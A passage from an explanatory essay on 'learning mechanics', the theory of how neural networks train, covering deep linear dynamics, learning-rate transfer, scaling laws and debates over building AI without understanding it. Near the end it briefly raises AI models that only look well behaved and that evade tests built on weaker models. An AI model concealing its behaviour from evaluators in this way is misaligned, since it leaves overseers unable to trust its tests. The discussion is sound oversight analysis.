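Learning is slow when s is small, speeds up as s grows, and stops when s reaches σ. Saxe and colleagues showed that with suitable data and starting weights, a larger network learns each independent pattern in the data by its own copy of this equation. Suppose there is a strong pattern with σ = 3, such as the difference between plants and animals, and a weak one with σ = 1, such as the difference between two kinds of bird. If both start at s = 0.001, training goes like this:

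| Time | Strong pattern (target 3) | Weak pattern (target 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 3.99 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 |

The network has almost finished learning the strong pattern before it makes much progress on the weak one. With one layer instead of two, the equation would be ds/dt = σ − s, and both patterns would be about equally complete at every moment. The order therefore comes from having more than one layer. The example also shows that an ability can appear fairly suddenly even though the learning rule never changes.

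Ordinary networks also often learn simple patterns first, so the solution is a useful guide to what to look for in them. But a deep linear network can learn only linear relations, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet a general solvable model of networks non-linear in both their inputs and weights.

### What the theory can already do

The best practical result of learning mechanics is a way to choose the learning rate. In a standard transformer setup, the best rate falls as the network gets wider, so engineers have to search for it again at each size. A method called the Maximal Update Parameterization scales the network's settings with its width so that the best rate stays nearly constant. Engineers can then find the rate on a small network and use it on a large one. The method passes a version of the control test and the transfer test, although it controls training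 rather than what the finished model does. The theory strictly applies only to infinitely wide networks and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at practical sizes.

The theory has made less progress on scaling laws. Nobody can yet explain why loss follows a power law in realistic networks, or calculate α and β before training. Many theorists suspect that the answer lies in the structure of the data. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (Batterman and Woodward, 2025) makes a similar argument about why networks can recognise images they have never seen. Classical learning theory allows for any kind of data, so it gives no useful guarantee for a network flexible enough to memorise its examples. Real photographs are more regular: at many scales, brightness usually changes slowly within an object and sharply at its edges. Batterman and Woodward argue that networks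 succeed because training adapts them to such patterns. They add that this would not explain why a particular network makes one decision rather than another.

### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues compare solvable networks to the hydrogen atom, and scaling laws to Kepler's and Boyle's laws, which were known before anyone could explain them. They also compare very wide networks to a gas, a comparison that Lillicrap and Kording had rejected for brains because each neuron may be unique. Both sides can be right about different questions, since the average loss may not depend on what any one unit has learned even though the model's ability to name the capital of Texas does.

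In their scheme, learning mechanics is the physics of deep learning, mechanistic interpretability is its biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals is its psychology. They match these roughly to Marr's three levels, with physics at the bottom. The study of training is therefore at the bottom, while Ku and colleagues put the training objective at the top. This difference supports Angelou's complaint about leaky levels.

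Simon and colleagues also reply to the objection that researchers have tried for decades without success. They answer that large trained networks are recent, that experiments on them are quick, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. Another objection is that solvable networks are far too primitive to explain language models. They answer that partial theories can be useful, as the work on learning rates shows. They accept that a theory of training also needs a theory of data. They also accept that psychology has to be studied in its own right, which means that a successful learning mechanics might still not reveal what a model will try to do.

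Simon and colleagues give a less convincing reply to a fifth objection, that AI will understand itself before people do. They think AI working alone is unlikely to suddenly solve the theory of deep learning, but by October The Straits Times was describing AI as surpassing human abilities in fields from mathematics to programming. Their other answer, which doesn't depend on a forecast, is that people who want to oversee AI need a theory they can follow themselves, whoever discovers it.

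### Building without understanding

Engineers built language models without a theory of how minds work, and researchers had argued for years about whether this was possible or wise. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the hope of creating intelligence by copying features of the brain without understanding them. He argued that a machine may share some visible features with a brain but lack whatever makes the brain intelligent, just as adding feathers to a machine doesn't make it fly.

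The objection has turned out to be a poor forecast of what would work. Engineers borrowed little from the brain beyond simple units with adjustable connections, and relied on training for most of the rest. They didn't need to know why a change helped, because they could measure whether it lowered the loss. The objection has held up better as a warning about control, since a low loss doesn't show what a model will do in untested situations.

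Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that this kind of success was typical. AI researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computation eventually did better. In chess, programs that used massive search beat those that relied on human knowledge of the game, and general methods also overtook hand-built knowledge in Go, speech recognition and vision. Sutton concluded that minds are too complicated to build by hand, and that researchers should build in only methods that let a system discover things for itself.

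Some researchers who worry about advanced AI accept much of this history but regret its result. Early AI researchers wanted a working theory of thought, and most of their successors have stopped looking for one. Without a theory, regulators may be unable to tell a real safety method from one that only makes models look well behaved. Tests on weak models may also mislead, because a stronger model may have opportunities that the tests could not include. Similarly, Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions for two centuries but fails near the speed of light.

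A common reply is that early theorists of thought had no intelligent machines to test their theories on, but theorists can now experiment freely on trained networks. Aviation developed in a similar way. The Wright brothers doubted the published data on wings, so they built a wind tunnel, tested more than 200 designs and used the results for their 1902 glider. Simon and colleagues likewise note that steam engines came before thermodynamics, which later explained much more than engines.

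Sutton's argument is also compatible with learning mechanics, because it studies the general method instead of trying to write down the contents of a mind. The remaining disagreement is about whether there is time to develop such a theory. Engineers could build and lose many steam engines before physicists explained them, and they learned something from each failure that helped with the next design. People who fear advanced AI doubt that its builders can count on surviving their worst failure.
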